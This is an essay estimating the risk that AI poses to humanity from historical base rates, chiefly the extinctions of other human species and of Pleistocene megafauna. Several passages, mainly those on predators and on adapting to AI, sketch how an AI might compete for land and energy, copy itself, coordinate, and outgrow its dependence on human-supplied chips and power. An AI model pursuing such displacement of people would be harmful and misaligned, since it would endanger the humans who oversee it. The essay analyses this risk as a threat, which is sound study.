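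The best evidence of late Denisovan survival is from Baishiya Karst Cave on the Tibetan Plateau. *Middle and Late Pleistocene Denisovan subsistence at Baishiya Karst Cave* describes a rib whose proteins identify it as Denisovan, from a layer 48,000 to 32,000 years old. Its owner could have lived while the interbreeding was still going on elsewhere, or late enough that Denisovans outlasted the Neanderthals by several thousand years. *Ancient genomes reveal basal Asian ancestries and dynamic population interactions over time* puts Denisovans on the plateau from 160,000 until possibly about 40,000 years ago. Homo sapiens may have arrived there before the peak of the last ice age, so the two could have overlapped, but no site has evidence that they did.

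Researchers can say very little about why the Denisovans disappeared. Timmermann could check his model of the Neanderthals against a record of where and when they lived, but almost no such record exists for the Denisovans. At Baishiya, on a high, cold plateau, Denisovans butchered a wide range of animals for meat, marrow and hides and made tools from the bones. Their DNA suggests that they once lived across much of eastern Eurasia. People this adaptable don't seem especially vulnerable to a change in climate, but this is only a hint about why they disappeared.

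Most of the recent discoveries concern much earlier Denisovans. In June 2025 a Chinese team identified a nearly complete skull from Harbin, in northeastern China, as Denisovan, using proteins from the bone and DNA from hardened plaque on the teeth. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Second Quarter 2025* (2025) dates it to at least 146,000 years ago. Lewis (2025) notes in *First Near-Complete Denisovan Skull Reveals What This Ancient Human Cousin Looked Like* that researchers can now compare other fossils with the skull, even those with no surviving DNA or protein.

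Mishol, Herzlinger and colleagues reached the same answer by a different method in *Candidate Denisovan fossils identified through gene regulatory phenotyping* (2025). They used differences in how genes are switched on and off to predict what a Denisovan skull should look like, then compared the prediction with real skulls. The closest matches were Harbin, the Dali skull from China and Kabwe 1 from Zambia. An African match for an Asian lineage is surprising and may mean the method partly picks up features inherited from a common ancestor.

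The latest fossils identified as Denisovan are two bones from Xujiayao in northern China. Every Denisovan tested so far has the amino acid lysine at a certain position in collagen, the main protein of bone, where Neanderthals and living people have arginine. *Xujiayao Denisovan Fossils* (October 2026) reports that 57 protein fragments from a skull bone had lysine there and one had arginine. In a piece of jaw, 61 had lysine and one had arginine. The paper concludes that the bones were Denisovan and argues against *Homo juluensis*, a species that other researchers had proposed.

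This evidence doesn't show how the Denisovans disappeared, but it does lower the number of known human species, because fossils that once looked like several species turn out to be Denisovan. Other fossils could add a species. *Ancient Fossils Reveal a Mysterious Human Lineage in Southern China* (Cassella, 2026) reports on four teeth that some researchers attribute to another lineage, distinct from Neanderthals, Denisovans and Homo sapiens. The teeth are at least 43,000 years old, and some are over 100,000. If that attribution holds up and the lineage lasted as late as the youngest tooth, Homo sapiens might have met it too.

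It is easier to argue that Homo sapiens absorbed the Denisovans than that they absorbed the Neanderthals, because Denisovans left a larger share of DNA in Papuans and mixed with Homo sapiens repeatedly. But nobody has sequenced a Denisovan genome from their last few thousand years, so there is nothing to compare with the 16 late Neanderthals. We can count the Denisovans with some confidence as a group that met Homo sapiens, but the claim that Homo sapiens caused their disappearance is closer to an inference from timing.

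### *Homo floresiensis*

*Homo floresiensis* is the case most likely to mislead people who read the early reports. Archaeologists found the skeleton in 2003 in Liang Bua, a cave on Flores. They initially dated it to about 18,000 years ago and thought the species might have survived until 12,000 years ago. Homo sapiens had lived in the region for tens of thousands of years by then, so contact seemed almost certain.

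*Revised stratigraphy and chronology for Homo floresiensis at Liang Bua in Indonesia* (Sutikna, Tocheri, Morwood et al., 2016) showed that the dates were wrong because the layers of the cave had formed in a more complicated way than the excavators thought. The bones are about 100,000 to 60,000 years old, and stone tools that probably belong to the species are about 190,000 to 50,000 years old. The paper calls it "an open question" whether the species survived past 50,000 years ago and met Homo sapiens.

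*Abrupt onset of intensive human occupation 44,000 years ago* dates the last trace of *Homo floresiensis* at Liang Bua to 50,000 years ago and the first trace of *Homo sapiens* to 47,000 years ago. *Taphonomic analysis at Liang Bua reveals the behavioral and technological capabilities* (Veatch, Alamsyah and colleagues, 2026) puts the arrival of *Homo sapiens* at about 46,000 years ago. The gap between the traces of the two species is therefore 3,000 or 4,000 years.

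Dates from Liang Bua alone can't show when Homo floresiensis died out or when Homo sapiens reached Flores. Homo floresiensis may have survived elsewhere on the island after leaving the cave, and Homo sapiens may have landed long before any of them camped there. This is hard to check because archaeologists know of only one other site in the island chain, Laili on Timor, with sediment old enough to predate Homo sapiens. Nobody seems to have lived at Laili until about 44,000 years ago.

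Drought could explain why *Homo floresiensis* disappeared, even if Homo sapiens played no part. The University of Wollongong's *Severe drought linked to the decline of the hobbits 61,000 years ago* describes a December 2025 study of stalagmites from a cave a few hundred metres from Liang Bua. A stalagmite's chemistry changes with rainfall as it grows. The stalagmites record a drying trend from about 76,000 years ago and severe summer drought between 61,000 and 55,000 years ago, when summer rainfall was about half what it is today. *Stegodon*, a small extinct relative of elephants, declined steeply at Liang Bua around 61,000 years ago.

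*Homo floresiensis* depended partly on *Stegodon* for food. To learn how it got the meat, Veatch and colleagues fed a goat carcass to a Komodo dragon at Zoo Atlanta and studied the tooth marks on the bones. They then examined 3,155 *Stegodon* fragments from Liang Bua and found 100 tooth marks and 54 cuts from stone tools. The cuts were mostly on parts with little meat, which suggests that the dragons ate first and *Homo floresiensis* scavenged what was left. There was also no sign that *Homo floresiensis* used fire. None of the 4,240 rodent bones from the older layers was burnt, compared with about a fifth of those from later layers left by *Homo sapiens*. A species that scavenged its meat and ate it raw, on an island losing its water and its largest plant-eater, would have been in trouble even without *Homo sapiens*.

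But the drought doesn't quite fit the end date. Its worst phase ended about 55,000 years ago, and *Homo floresiensis* seems to have kept using the cave for another 5,000 years, if Sutikna and colleagues are right about who made the last tools. Mike Gagan, one of the scientists behind the stalagmite study, thinks the hobbits may have met Homo sapiens elsewhere on the island as they searched for water and prey. *Lithic Miniaturization Provides a Signature of an MIS4‐3 Southern Dispersal* notes that the pygmy elephant and a giant stork disappeared at about the time Homo sapiens replaced *Homo floresiensis* at Liang Bua, and that a volcanic eruption separates the layers before and after the change. Drought, the eruption or the arrival of Homo sapiens could each have been responsible, and the 3,000-year gap is too long to tell which was.

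*Homo floresiensis* went extinct and left no known descendants. In 2018, Serena Tucci and colleagues looked for DNA from an unknown human species in the genomes of short people who live near Liang Bua and found none. The outcome is therefore clearer than for Neanderthals or Denisovans, but it is unproven that *Homo sapiens* met the species or had anything to do with its extinction.

### Species with little or no evidence of contact

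*Homo luzonensis*, a small human species from the Philippines, is a similar case with even less evidence. According to *A Late Pleistocene archaic human tooth from Gua Dagang (Trader's Cave)*, its remains at Callao Cave on Luzon are about 67,000 years old. Nobody knows how long it lasted after that, or whether it ever met *Homo sapiens*.

*Homo erectus* probably died out too early to meet *Homo sapiens*. Its last known remains, from Ngandong on Java, are 117,000 to 108,000 years old, and Raia and colleagues date the arrival of *Homo sapiens* in the region to about 60,000 years ago. A new find could shrink this gap of about 50,000 years, but for now *Homo erectus* is one of the better examples of a human species that went extinct without *Homo sapiens* playing a part.

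*Homo naledi* lived in South Africa about 335,000 to 236,000 years ago. Early *Homo sapiens* were also in Africa for part of that time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite a *Homo sapiens* fossil from Morocco that is about 315,000 years old. No site has evidence that the two species met, and nobody knows when or why *Homo naledi* disappeared.

Homo sapiens may also have met groups that have no known fossils. Raia and colleagues mention the possibility that two further groups in eastern Asia, either species or distinct populations, contributed to the DNA of living people. If so, the list of encounters is too short, and the missing cases would all look like absorption, because they could only have been detected through DNA in living people.

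### Counting the cases

In the comments on Freitas-Groff's report, a reader called Linch thought that people facing AI were more like a non-sapiens human watching Homo sapiens arrive than like a mammoth or a lion. Other humans lived more like Homo sapiens than those animals did, so they would have competed more with Homo sapiens for the same resources. AI might likewise compete with people more than people ever did with elephants.

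Freitas-Groff basically agreed and found the base rate very unclear. As far as he could tell, Homo sapiens had caused the extinction of only Neanderthals and possibly *Homo floresiensis*, and he found the suggestions about *Homo floresiensis* "pretty rough". Counting only Neanderthals gave one of about eighteen species in the genus *Homo*, or roughly 6%. This looked similar to his existing averages of 0.5–6% for species in general, so he gave that reference class more weight and didn't add a separate one for humans.

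Linch then asked whether he really found the climate explanation credible, since most researchers no longer think climate was the main reason large animals disappeared. He replied that it seemed to have the most support in the literature. He wasn't sure that the lesson from large animals applied to *Homo*, because most *Homo* extinctions happened much earlier. He also wouldn't count a species as extinct in the relevant sense if it had interbred with the larger population of Homo sapiens.

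His point about timing is correct, but it undermines his denominator. The genus *Homo* is at least 2.8 million years old, and *Homo sapiens* has existed for only about the last 300,000 years. *Homo habilis* and several other early species died out long before that. *Homo sapiens* can't have harmed them, but they can't count as survivors of an encounter either, so they don't belong in the denominator.

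A fairer denominator would at least leave out every species that was gone before Homo sapiens evolved. On a generous count, that leaves seven extinct species: Neanderthals, Denisovans, *Homo floresiensis*, *Homo luzonensis*, *Homo naledi*, late *Homo erectus* and late *Homo heidelbergensis*. One loss in seven is 14%, more than double Freitas-Groff's figure. Seven is still too many, since most of these species probably never met Homo sapiens and only two certainly did. Freitas-Groff gave his figure in reply to a question in a comment thread and said the matter was too unclear for a number to add anything, so it would be unfair to treat it as a finding. But the figure helped persuade him that extinct humans point to about the same risk as other species, and with a denominator of two or three they point to a higher one.

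Another difficulty is that he refuses to count interbreeding as extinction. Applied strictly, that rule means the Neanderthals, his only loss, no longer count as one. The Denisovans don't count either, which leaves *Homo floresiensis* as the only loss among the three species usually listed. Both tallies therefore have one loss, but for different species. If *Homo floresiensis* is also excluded because its contact with *Homo sapiens* is unproven, the strict rule gives no losses in two cases.

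| Tally | Species in the denominator | Species counted as lost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | Neanderthals, Denisovans, *Homo floresiensis* | All three | No proof that *Homo floresiensis* met Homo sapiens |
| 2 of 2 | Neanderthals, Denisovans | Both | Only two cases, and it counts absorption as loss |
| 1 of 3 | Neanderthals, Denisovans, *Homo floresiensis* | *Homo floresiensis* | The only loss is the species with no proven contact |
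| 1 of about 18 | Roughly all known species of *Homo* | Neanderthals | Includes species that died out before Homo sapiens existed |

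## Large animals as cases

Large animals provide hundreds of cases, compared with only a handful from extinct humans. About 50,000 years ago, South America had ground sloths weighing over a tonne, and Australia had *Diprotodon*, an equally heavy relative of the wombat. Both are extinct, as are most of the other giant animals that Homo sapiens met while spreading out of Africa. Large animals resemble people less closely than Neanderthals do, but their number allows comparisons across continents and body sizes, which help to separate the effect of Homo sapiens' arrival from other factors.

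### How many species died out

*The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) gives the most thorough recent count. It uses a database of the mammals known from the past 129,000 years and excludes humans, sea mammals and species found only on islands. Of 292 species weighing at least 45 kg, 151 (52%) died out, most of them within the last 50,000 years.

| Adult weight | Species | Died out | Share lost |
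|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 kg | 48 | 40 | 83% |
| 500–1,000 kg | 27 | 15 | 56% |
| 100–500 kg | 119 | 65 | 55% |
| 45–100 kg | 98 | 31 | 32% |
| 22–45 kg | 86 | 18 | 21% |
| 1–22 kg | 784 | 25 | 3% |
| Under 1 kg | 3,705 | 27 | 0.7% |
| All mammals | 4,867 | 221 | 4.5% |

Writers on AI have mostly used older figures. Freitas-Groff took two of his from Barnosky's *Megafauna Biomass Tradeoff as a Driver of Quaternary and Future Extinctions* (2008), which found that half of megafauna species and two-thirds of megafauna genera had disappeared. A genus is a group of closely related species, such as the one that includes lions and tigers. Barnosky counted at least 178 species lost and about 183 surviving, so the species figure agrees well with the newer count.

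A genus disappears only when every species in it does, but the figure for genera is still higher because the losses fell mostly on small genera. Barnosky counted at least 101 lost genera, which can't have had many more than 178 species between them, an average of fewer than two each. If 101 is two-thirds of the total, about 50 genera survived, with an average of three or four species each. If a continent has four genera of one species each and one genus of six, and the four lone species die out, it loses 40% of its species and 80% of its genera.

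Humans are one species, so the species figure is the natural one to use. The 67% figure for genera is the highest Freitas-Groff found for what newly capable species do to others, and it is that high only because it counts genera rather than species.

Losses also varied greatly by continent. The table gives Barnosky's figures for megafauna genera beside the newer figures for mammal species of every size. Both include animals that disappeared from a continent but survived elsewhere, like the horse in North America.

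| Continent | Megafauna genera lost | All mammal species lost |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 88% | 12% |
| South America | 83% | 5% |
| North America | 72% | 7% |
| Eurasia | 35% | 4% |
| Africa | 21% | 3% |

### The claim that 34% of all mammals died out

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt used the extinctions to think about modern dangers, including AI. He mistakenly wrote that "around 34% of all mammals" went extinct between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago. The table behind the figure lists only species weighing at least 10 kg, and 168 of those 493 species died out. About three-quarters of the mammal species in the newer count weigh less than a kilogram. Freitas-Groff used the same 34% with the correct label, "large and medium-sized mammals".

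The label matters because Steinhardt compares the 34% with the background rate at which species die out in ordinary times. He estimates this rate at about one extinction per species per million years, so 4% of species should disappear in 40,000 years. A 34% loss would be more than eight times that. But only 4.5% of all mammal species were lost, which is close to the 4% expected.

The comparison with the background rate probably doesn't work for small animals. The recorded loss of 4.5% of mammal species over 129,000 years is lower than the 13% that the background rate predicts, which taken literally would mean that Homo sapiens had no effect on the average mammal. Small, fragile bones survive less often than large ones, and some small species may have vanished without leaving fossils that scientists have found. The background rate is also uncertain. Steinhardt notes that published estimates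 can differ by a factor of four, and that fossils make a species look extinct when it has only evolved into another one.

His conclusion still holds for large animals. Of the 292 megafauna species, 151 died out, compared with about 12 expected at an extinction rate of 4% and about 38 at 13%.

### How wide to make the class

The extinction rate falls steeply as the reference class gets wider, from 52% of megafauna to 34% of mammals over 10 kg and 4.5% of all mammals. Lister (2011), in *Fifty Thousand Years of Extinction*, uses the widest class, all living things, and estimates that fewer than a thousand species were lost, or about 0.01%.

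Most of the species in the denominator of that last figure are insects and other small creatures that Stone Age people neither hunted nor competed with. Like the early human species that died out before Homo sapiens existed, these species didn't really have an encounter that could have ended badly, so the figure is weak evidence that a more intelligent newcomer is almost harmless.

By body weight, people belong in the 45–100 kg band, where 32% of species died out. Weight matters because large animals were worth hunting and breed slowly, so their populations recover slowly from each death. People also breed slowly, and although AI systems would have no use for human meat, they might want the land and energy that people use. In these respects people are more like mammoths than mice, which is a reason to prefer one of the narrower classes.

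Freitas-Groff also included a projection, based on the Red List, that 15.9% of all mammal species will die out within 100 years, more than three times the share lost over the previous 129,000 years. Conservation could still prevent some of these extinctions. The causes are also different now. Steinhardt sorted the threats to living species using data published in 2010 and found that habitat destruction threatened the most species, about 360, while invasive species threatened about 250 and hunting and fishing about 130. Harm as a side effect of land use seems closer than hunting to what most people fear from AI.

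### Whether people or the climate killed them

Homo sapiens reached many places around the time the last ice age was disrupting their climates, so researchers have argued for decades about whether people or climate killed the large animals there. The answer changes the base rate, because species that would have died out anyway are not evidence of the danger a newcomer poses. If climate alone would have killed off a quarter of the 151 lost megafauna species, the share of all megafauna species lost because of people falls from 52% to 39%.

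Earlier changes in climate help separate the causes. Ice sheets had advanced and retreated about every 100,000 years for roughly a million years, and several earlier cold periods were more severe than the last one. Svenning and colleagues point out that those changes killed off many trees in Europe and many molluscs, but not large animals in particular. Elephants and their relatives lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million, and disappeared from both only around the end of the last ice age.

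Comparing dates is another way to tell whether climate or people caused the extinctions. Extinctions should cluster around the worst climates if climate was responsible, and follow human arrival if people were. Most of the Australian losses fall between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago, while those in the Americas began around 20,000 to 15,000 years ago. Madagascar lost its giant animals about 1,000 years ago and New Zealand about 600 years ago, both long after the ice age.

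Islands provide the best test of whether people or climate caused the extinctions, because an island and the nearby mainland undergo similar climate changes, but people often reached the island thousands of years later. Ground sloths survived on the Caribbean islands until about 4,000 years ago, long after the mainland sloths had died out. If climate change killed the mainland sloths, the survival of the island sloths needs explaining.

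Fungal spores give more precise dates. Some fungi grow on the dung of large plant-eaters, and their spores collect in lake mud, so a sudden drop in spores shows when the animals became rare. In eastern North America the spores declined before the Younger Dryas, a sharp cold spell that began about 12,900 years ago. In Australia they declined about 41,000 years ago, when the climate was changing little. In southeastern Brazil, however, the decline overlapped with a change to a wetter climate.

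Hunters could drive a species to extinction without killing many animals each year. If births in a herd of 1,000 exceed natural deaths by 2% a year and hunters kill 3% a year, the herd shrinks by 1% a year and falls to about ten animals in 460 years. Each generation would see at most a gradual decline. Svenning and colleagues accept that extinction often took thousands of years and reject the older "blitzkrieg" theory, in which hunters swept quickly across a continent and wiped out the animals as they went.

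Several studies have tested the two causes worldwide. Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, mapped the lost mammals of at least 10 kg country by country. They found that the severity of extinction followed the history of human settlement, while climate contributed little. Juraj Bergman and colleagues, in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, used the genomes of 139 living species to estimate past population sizes and found that 91% had declined. The declines became universal between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, which fits the spread of Homo sapiens better than it fits changes in climate. The total number of large animals fell by 92–95% over the past 50,000 years. Counting only extinctions therefore misses the losses of many species that survived with a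 small fraction of their former numbers.

Svenning co-wrote Sandom's paper and Bergman co-wrote Svenning's, so these aren't independent opinions. Global analyses led by researchers elsewhere, including one by Tobias Andermann and colleagues in 2020, also found that humans played the dominant role in the extinctions.

The best-known recent study on the other side, by Mathew Stewart and colleagues (2021), covers North America. It used the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a rough measure of how many large animals and people were alive, and compared both with temperature. The animals declined when the climate cooled, and the researchers found no lasting link with the number of people. *Destructive by nature?*, an essay on the extinctions and today's environmental crisis, contrasts this study with *Megafauna extinctions in the late-Quaternary are linked to human range expansion*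 (2023), which reports an "overriding impact" of Homo sapiens. Both studies used sophisticated models but reached opposite conclusions.

Svenning and colleagues reply that the climate was always changing, so a study of one region over a short period can easily link extinctions to it. Surviving species also declined and moved when the climate changed, and they recovered. This is a good reply, but such a study can just as easily make human arrival look decisive. The global pattern is less open to this objection.

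Some evidence weighs against people as the cause of the extinctions. Archaeologists have found no kill sites in Australia or New Guinea. Barnosky notes that the first wave of extinctions in Alaska and the Yukon came as the climate cooled, when few if any people were there, and that people had been in South America for more than 3,000 years before its large animals began to die out. According to *Warming, thresholds and extinctions*, scientists have few direct dates for when species disappeared, which has helped prolong the debate.

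Many researchers therefore attribute the extinctions to both people and climate. *Quantitative global analysis of the role of climate and people* (2012) compared the dates of extinctions on five landmasses with human arrival and climate. Models that included both causes fitted best. Lister describes a growing view that people played a critical role, but only because the climate had already reduced and scattered the herds.

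*The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025) reviewed 360 papers. Of these, 82 attributed the extinctions mainly to people, 82 to climate and 71 to a combination, while about a third didn't name a main cause. Papers in ecology journals tended to attribute them to people, and papers in journals about the ice ages to climate. Among recent papers that named a cause, 28% chose climate, 38% people and 35% both. Linch, who questioned Freitas-Groff's climate explanation, was right that climate alone is now a minority view, but researchers haven't agreed that people alone were responsible either.

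Steinhardt follows a 2006 review by Paul Koch and Anthony Barnosky, which attributed nearly all the losses in Australia and on most islands to people, those in North America mainly to people with some contribution from climate, and those in Eurasia mostly to climate. That still seems a reasonable summary, though newer evidence has strengthened the case that people were responsible. The losses were heaviest in Australia and the Americas, so the rate of extinction caused by people is high even if climate caused every loss in Eurasia.

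### Why Africa lost so few

Africa lost 21% of its megafauna genera, while the Americas and Australia lost 72–88%, although Homo sapiens had lived in Africa for far longer. The usual explanation is that African animals evolved alongside hominins for hundreds of thousands of years or more. As hominins slowly became better hunters, animals that were warier or harder to catch left more offspring. Animals in Australia and the Americas had not adapted in this way when skilled hunters arrived. On islands, where many species had never faced a comparable predator, people also brought dogs, pigs and rats.

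Nobody has shown exactly what the African animals' defences were. Svenning and colleagues suggest that they may have resembled changes seen in animals hunted today, such as smaller bodies and faster breeding, but they also offer two explanations that don't involve adaptation. Diseases that had evolved alongside humans may have kept human numbers low in Africa, or the most vulnerable African species may have died out much earlier, leaving only the hardier ones to count. Giant tortoises fit the second explanation, because the largest disappeared first in Africa, then in mainland Eurasia, and only much later in Australia and the Americas.

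The idea of early losses fits Africa's largest plant-eaters less well. *Lower speciation, not higher extinction, drove African megaherbivore diversity collapse* traces their decline back about 4 million years, before any hominin could have hunted them effectively, and attributes it to fewer new species evolving. If so, hominins didn't wipe out the vulnerable giants early, and adaptation or disease has to explain more of why others survived. Researchers have also studied mainland Africa much less than the Americas or Australia, so it may have lost more species than they know about.

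### Whether people could adapt to AI

An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, suggests that if animals that evolved alongside people in Africa mostly survived, people who develop alongside AI might also learn to live with it. It also cites dogs, which did well by forming a partnership with humans. A commenter was less hopeful, pointing out that Homo sapiens is the last of perhaps a dozen species of upright, highly social apes and suggesting that people could die out like the others.

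One objection to the hopeful reading is that AI could improve too fast for people to adapt through natural selection. An African species with a 20-year generation had about 15,000 generations in the 300,000 years that Homo sapiens has existed. AI developers release new models several times a year, so people could go from the first weak systems to very capable ones within a single human generation.

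Africa provides evidence for this objection. According to Aarhus University's *The evidence is mounting*, the losses that did occur there followed cultural advances among humans. Barnosky reported that more than 40% of Africa's megafauna species had become extinct or threatened in recent decades. Adaptation may have protected these animals while human technology improved slowly, but it has helped much less since technology began improving quickly and brought guns and modern farms. That is a bad sign for people if AI keeps improving quickly.

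People, however, don't have to wait for natural selection. An antelope species becomes more wary only after its less wary members have died, while people can pass laws, test systems before using them, or change what they do after reading about an accident in another country. The African extinction rate could therefore overstate the risk to people as well as understate it. A lower risk seems plausible if AI gives warnings that people have time to act on, and much less plausible if it doesn't. The fossil record doesn't show whether there will be such warnings.

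### When a predator causes extinction

Most predators never wipe out their prey, and Steinhardt explains why. Prey evolve better defences as predators improve, and when prey become rare the predators starve, which lets the prey recover. He concludes that a predator usually causes extinction only if two conditions hold:

1. It enters a new environment where the prey haven't adapted to it.
2. It eats several species, so it can finish off one of them without its own numbers collapsing.

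Homo sapiens met both conditions outside Africa. People ate plants and small game as well as mammoths, so they didn't starve when mammoths became scarce and could go on killing the few that were left. Steinhardt adds that people could live almost anywhere, hunt in coordinated groups and use tools. Similarly, a disease is more likely to wipe out a species if it can also live in another host that it doesn't kill.

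He thinks AI shares several of these properties. It can copy itself and adapt quickly to new data, people aren't adapted to it, and it might learn to coordinate in much larger groups than humans can. The second condition is more doubtful for now. AI systems can copy their own software, but they run on chips and electricity that people supply. A system that killed those people would be like a predator that had eaten its only prey. This protection would disappear if machines could build and maintain everything they need, so automating factories and power supply may affect the risk as much as intelligence does.

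Steinhardt didn't turn the animal record into a probability of human extinction. In a separate estimate, he counted wars, famines and epidemics since 1500 and found that a disaster killing a tenth of the world's population happens about once in 500 years, which gives a 5% chance in 25 years. He expected AI to add ten percentage points, based on his own judgment.

He also looked for evidence that more intelligent species often drive less intelligent ones extinct, and found none. The closest was a 2022 study by Jacob Dembitzer and colleagues, which reported that more intelligent mammals were less likely to die out in these extinctions. That is mildly encouraging for people, who are more intelligent than any of the animals counted, but Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours and also disappeared.

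## Which newcomers count as more intelligent, and how many there have been

Neanderthals are the clearest loss in the human record, but their fate is evidence about more intelligent newcomers only if Homo sapiens was more intelligent than they were. Many researchers now doubt that it was, and Neanderthal brains were slightly larger than ours on average. A fair count also has to include intelligent species that did little harm. Freitas-Groff gets an extinction rate of 50% or 0.11% from the same list of lost megafauna, depending on which animals he treats as intelligent.

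### Whether Homo sapiens was cleverer than Neanderthals

Villa and Roebroeks (2014), in *Neandertal Demise*, checked eleven explanations for the Neanderthals' disappearance against the archaeological record. In eight of them, Homo sapiens had some superior ability or habit, such as full language, better weapons, a more varied diet or wider social networks. The other three were larger numbers of Homo sapiens, a cold climate and a volcanic eruption.

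They compared Neanderthals only with Homo sapiens who lived between 200,000 and 40,000 years ago. Earlier researchers had often compared Neanderthals with later Europeans, who carved figurines and painted caves. That comparison mistakes the results of thousands of years of accumulated invention for a difference between species, like concluding that people in 1700 had worse brains than ours because they had no electricity.

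About 70,000 years ago, Homo sapiens in southern Africa glued stone tools to handles with a mixture of plant gum, beeswax and powdered ochre, which they had to dry carefully by a fire. Some researchers took this as a sign of abstract reasoning. But European Neanderthals had been making pitch, also a glue, since about 200,000 years ago by heating bark to 340–400°C without oxygen.

Neanderthals ate birds, rabbits, aquatic foods and plants as well as big game. Researchers had contrasted Neanderthals' supposedly unchanging tools with two South African toolmaking traditions that each seemed to last less than 10,000 years. Newer dates from the Diepkloof site suggest those traditions lasted much longer, about as long as the European ones, though researchers still argue about the dates.

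Villa and Roebroeks found no adequate archaeological support for any of the eleven explanations. They accept, for example, that Homo sapiens may have had bows or spear-throwers before meeting Neanderthals, but say that nobody has solid evidence of it. Their finding doesn't show that the two species were equally intelligent, because grammar and memory don't fossilise.

*The false dichotomy* (2016) disputes that similar remains imply similar minds. It argues that the two species could have differed in ways that mattered to natural selection, including how they thought, without either being inferior. It points to the different shapes of their skulls.

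Schoenemann, Holloway and colleagues (2026), in *Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered*, tested how much we can learn from those shapes. Earlier researchers had estimated the size of Neanderthal brain regions by digitally stretching modern brain scans to fit the inside of fossil skulls, and had found differences from early Homo sapiens. Schoenemann's team applied the same kind of technique to living Americans and Chinese people. In 9 of 13 brain regions, these two groups differed more than Neanderthals and early Homo sapiens had. They estimated that the Neanderthal differences would imply a gap in mental ability of at most 0.14 standard deviations.

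That gap would be about two points on an IQ test, so a randomly chosen Homo sapiens would outscore a randomly chosen Neanderthal about 54% of the time.

The estimate is small partly because the size of a brain region is a poor predictor of ability. Schoenemann calls the correlation "very weak" in Live Science's *Neanderthals' brains weren't to blame for their demise, new study suggests*. If so, the method couldn't detect a larger gap caused by something else, such as a difference in how brain cells connect. The study is good evidence against inferring a large gap from skulls, but weaker evidence that there was no gap.

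A small gap might also have been enough. *Neanderthals may have been just as smart as modern human peers* (Cottier, 2026) quotes Naomichi Ogihara, who worked on the earlier skull research and thinks even a small average difference could matter over many generations. If Homo sapiens left 1% more descendants in each generation, their numbers would grow about sixteenfold relative to the Neanderthals' over the about 280 generations of a 7,000-year overlap. But nobody has shown that a gap of 0.14 standard deviations would bring even a 1% advantage.

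Genetics gives more direct evidence that the brains differed. An enzyme became less active in Homo sapiens after the split from Neanderthals, which changed the brain's chemistry (Ju, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *The activity and expression of adenylosuccinate lyase were reduced*). In the same study, female mice with the human version got to water more readily than their littermates. In *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications*, the human version of another gene changed the calls that mice make. It is hard to rank the intelligence of two human species from these results. A change in a protein can also spread through a whole population without having any effect (*Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults*).

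Archaeologists keep finding more evidence of sophisticated behavior in Neanderthals. *Evidence for symbolic use of ochre by Micoquian Neanderthals in Crimea* reports that Neanderthals there worked the pigment with techniques similar to those Homo sapiens used at southern African sites such as Blombos Cave.

All this is consistent with a modest difference in ability, but not one nearly as large as the gap between people and gorillas. Many specialists also explain the Neanderthals' disappearance without relying on a difference in ability. In a survey of 216 palaeoanthropologists, the prevailing view was that demography was the main cause (Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt 2021, *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*).

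The Neanderthals are therefore hard to use as a precedent for AI. If a tiny advantage in intelligence was enough for Homo sapiens to replace them, a large one looks alarming. If intelligence played no part, their replacement is evidence about population size and migration instead.

### Encounters that went the other way

Homo sapiens entered Neanderthal territory several times before settling there permanently. In 2019 Katerina Harvati and colleagues identified part of a skull from Apidima Cave in southern Greece as Homo sapiens and dated it to about 210,000 years ago. A second skull from the cave, about 170,000 years old, is Neanderthal. *Mapping Interactions of Homo neanderthalensis and Homo sapiens* treats the find as a sign that our species reached Europe more than 200,000 years ago. Some researchers dispute the identification because only the back of the older skull survives. If it's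 correct, Homo sapiens reached Greece and disappeared, and Neanderthals later lived in the same place.

The caves of Skhul and Qafzeh in Israel provide better evidence. Homo sapiens lived in the region between about 130,000 and 80,000 years ago, buried their dead there, and used pigments and ornaments. Villa and Roebroeks report that the region's fossils from the next 33,000 years are all Neanderthal. A Homo sapiens skull from nearby Manot Cave, published in 2015, is about 55,000 years old, which shortens the gap to about 25,000 years. Mandrin cave in France, where Neanderthals returned after Homo sapiens had visited, would be a third case.

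Nobody has evidence that Neanderthals drove Homo sapiens out of any of these places. A colder climate could have ended the population at Skhul and Qafzeh and let Neanderthals move south into empty land. But researchers also rely heavily on timing when they connect the Neanderthals' final disappearance to Homo sapiens. Anyone who accepts that inference should also take seriously the possibility that Neanderthals displaced Homo sapiens earlier.

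Some of the early arrivals also left DNA behind. People from the lineage leading to Homo sapiens joined the Neanderthals' ancestors and contributed about 5% of the Neanderthal genome. If we count absorption as a loss, these newcomers lost.

The early failures need explaining because the same species later succeeded. According to *Lithic Miniaturization Provides a Signature of an MIS4‐3 Southern Dispersal*, Homo sapiens lived in Eurasia long before the expansion that produced most non-African ancestry, so the later arrivals must have had some competitive advantage. The archaeologist Richard Klein has proposed a late mutation that improved the brain, but nobody has identified one. Better tools, larger groups or a milder climate could also explain the later success without any increase in intelligence.

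The estimated risk depends on whether each arrival of Homo sapiens or the whole history of contact counts as a trial. If Apidima, Skhul and Qafzeh, Mandrin, and the final expansion are four trials, Neanderthals survived the first three, over some 150,000 years, and died out in the fourth, which gives a risk of 25%. If the whole history is a single trial, the risk is 100%. The 25% figure is the better guide to what one particular arrival will do. But developers will keep building new AI systems, and people would have to survive all of them, so the single-trial figure is more relevant.

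### Judging a newcomer by the result

People often call Homo sapiens the superior species because it's the one still here. That reasoning is circular when it's used to calculate a base rate. Suppose ten clever species each entered new territory, and the residents died out in three cases. The rate is 3 in 10. If researchers then decide that the other seven newcomers weren't clever enough to count as superior, the rate for superior newcomers becomes 3 in 3. It would have been 100% even if the residents had died out in only one case. This is a **selection effect**, in which the way cases enter a sample determines the result.

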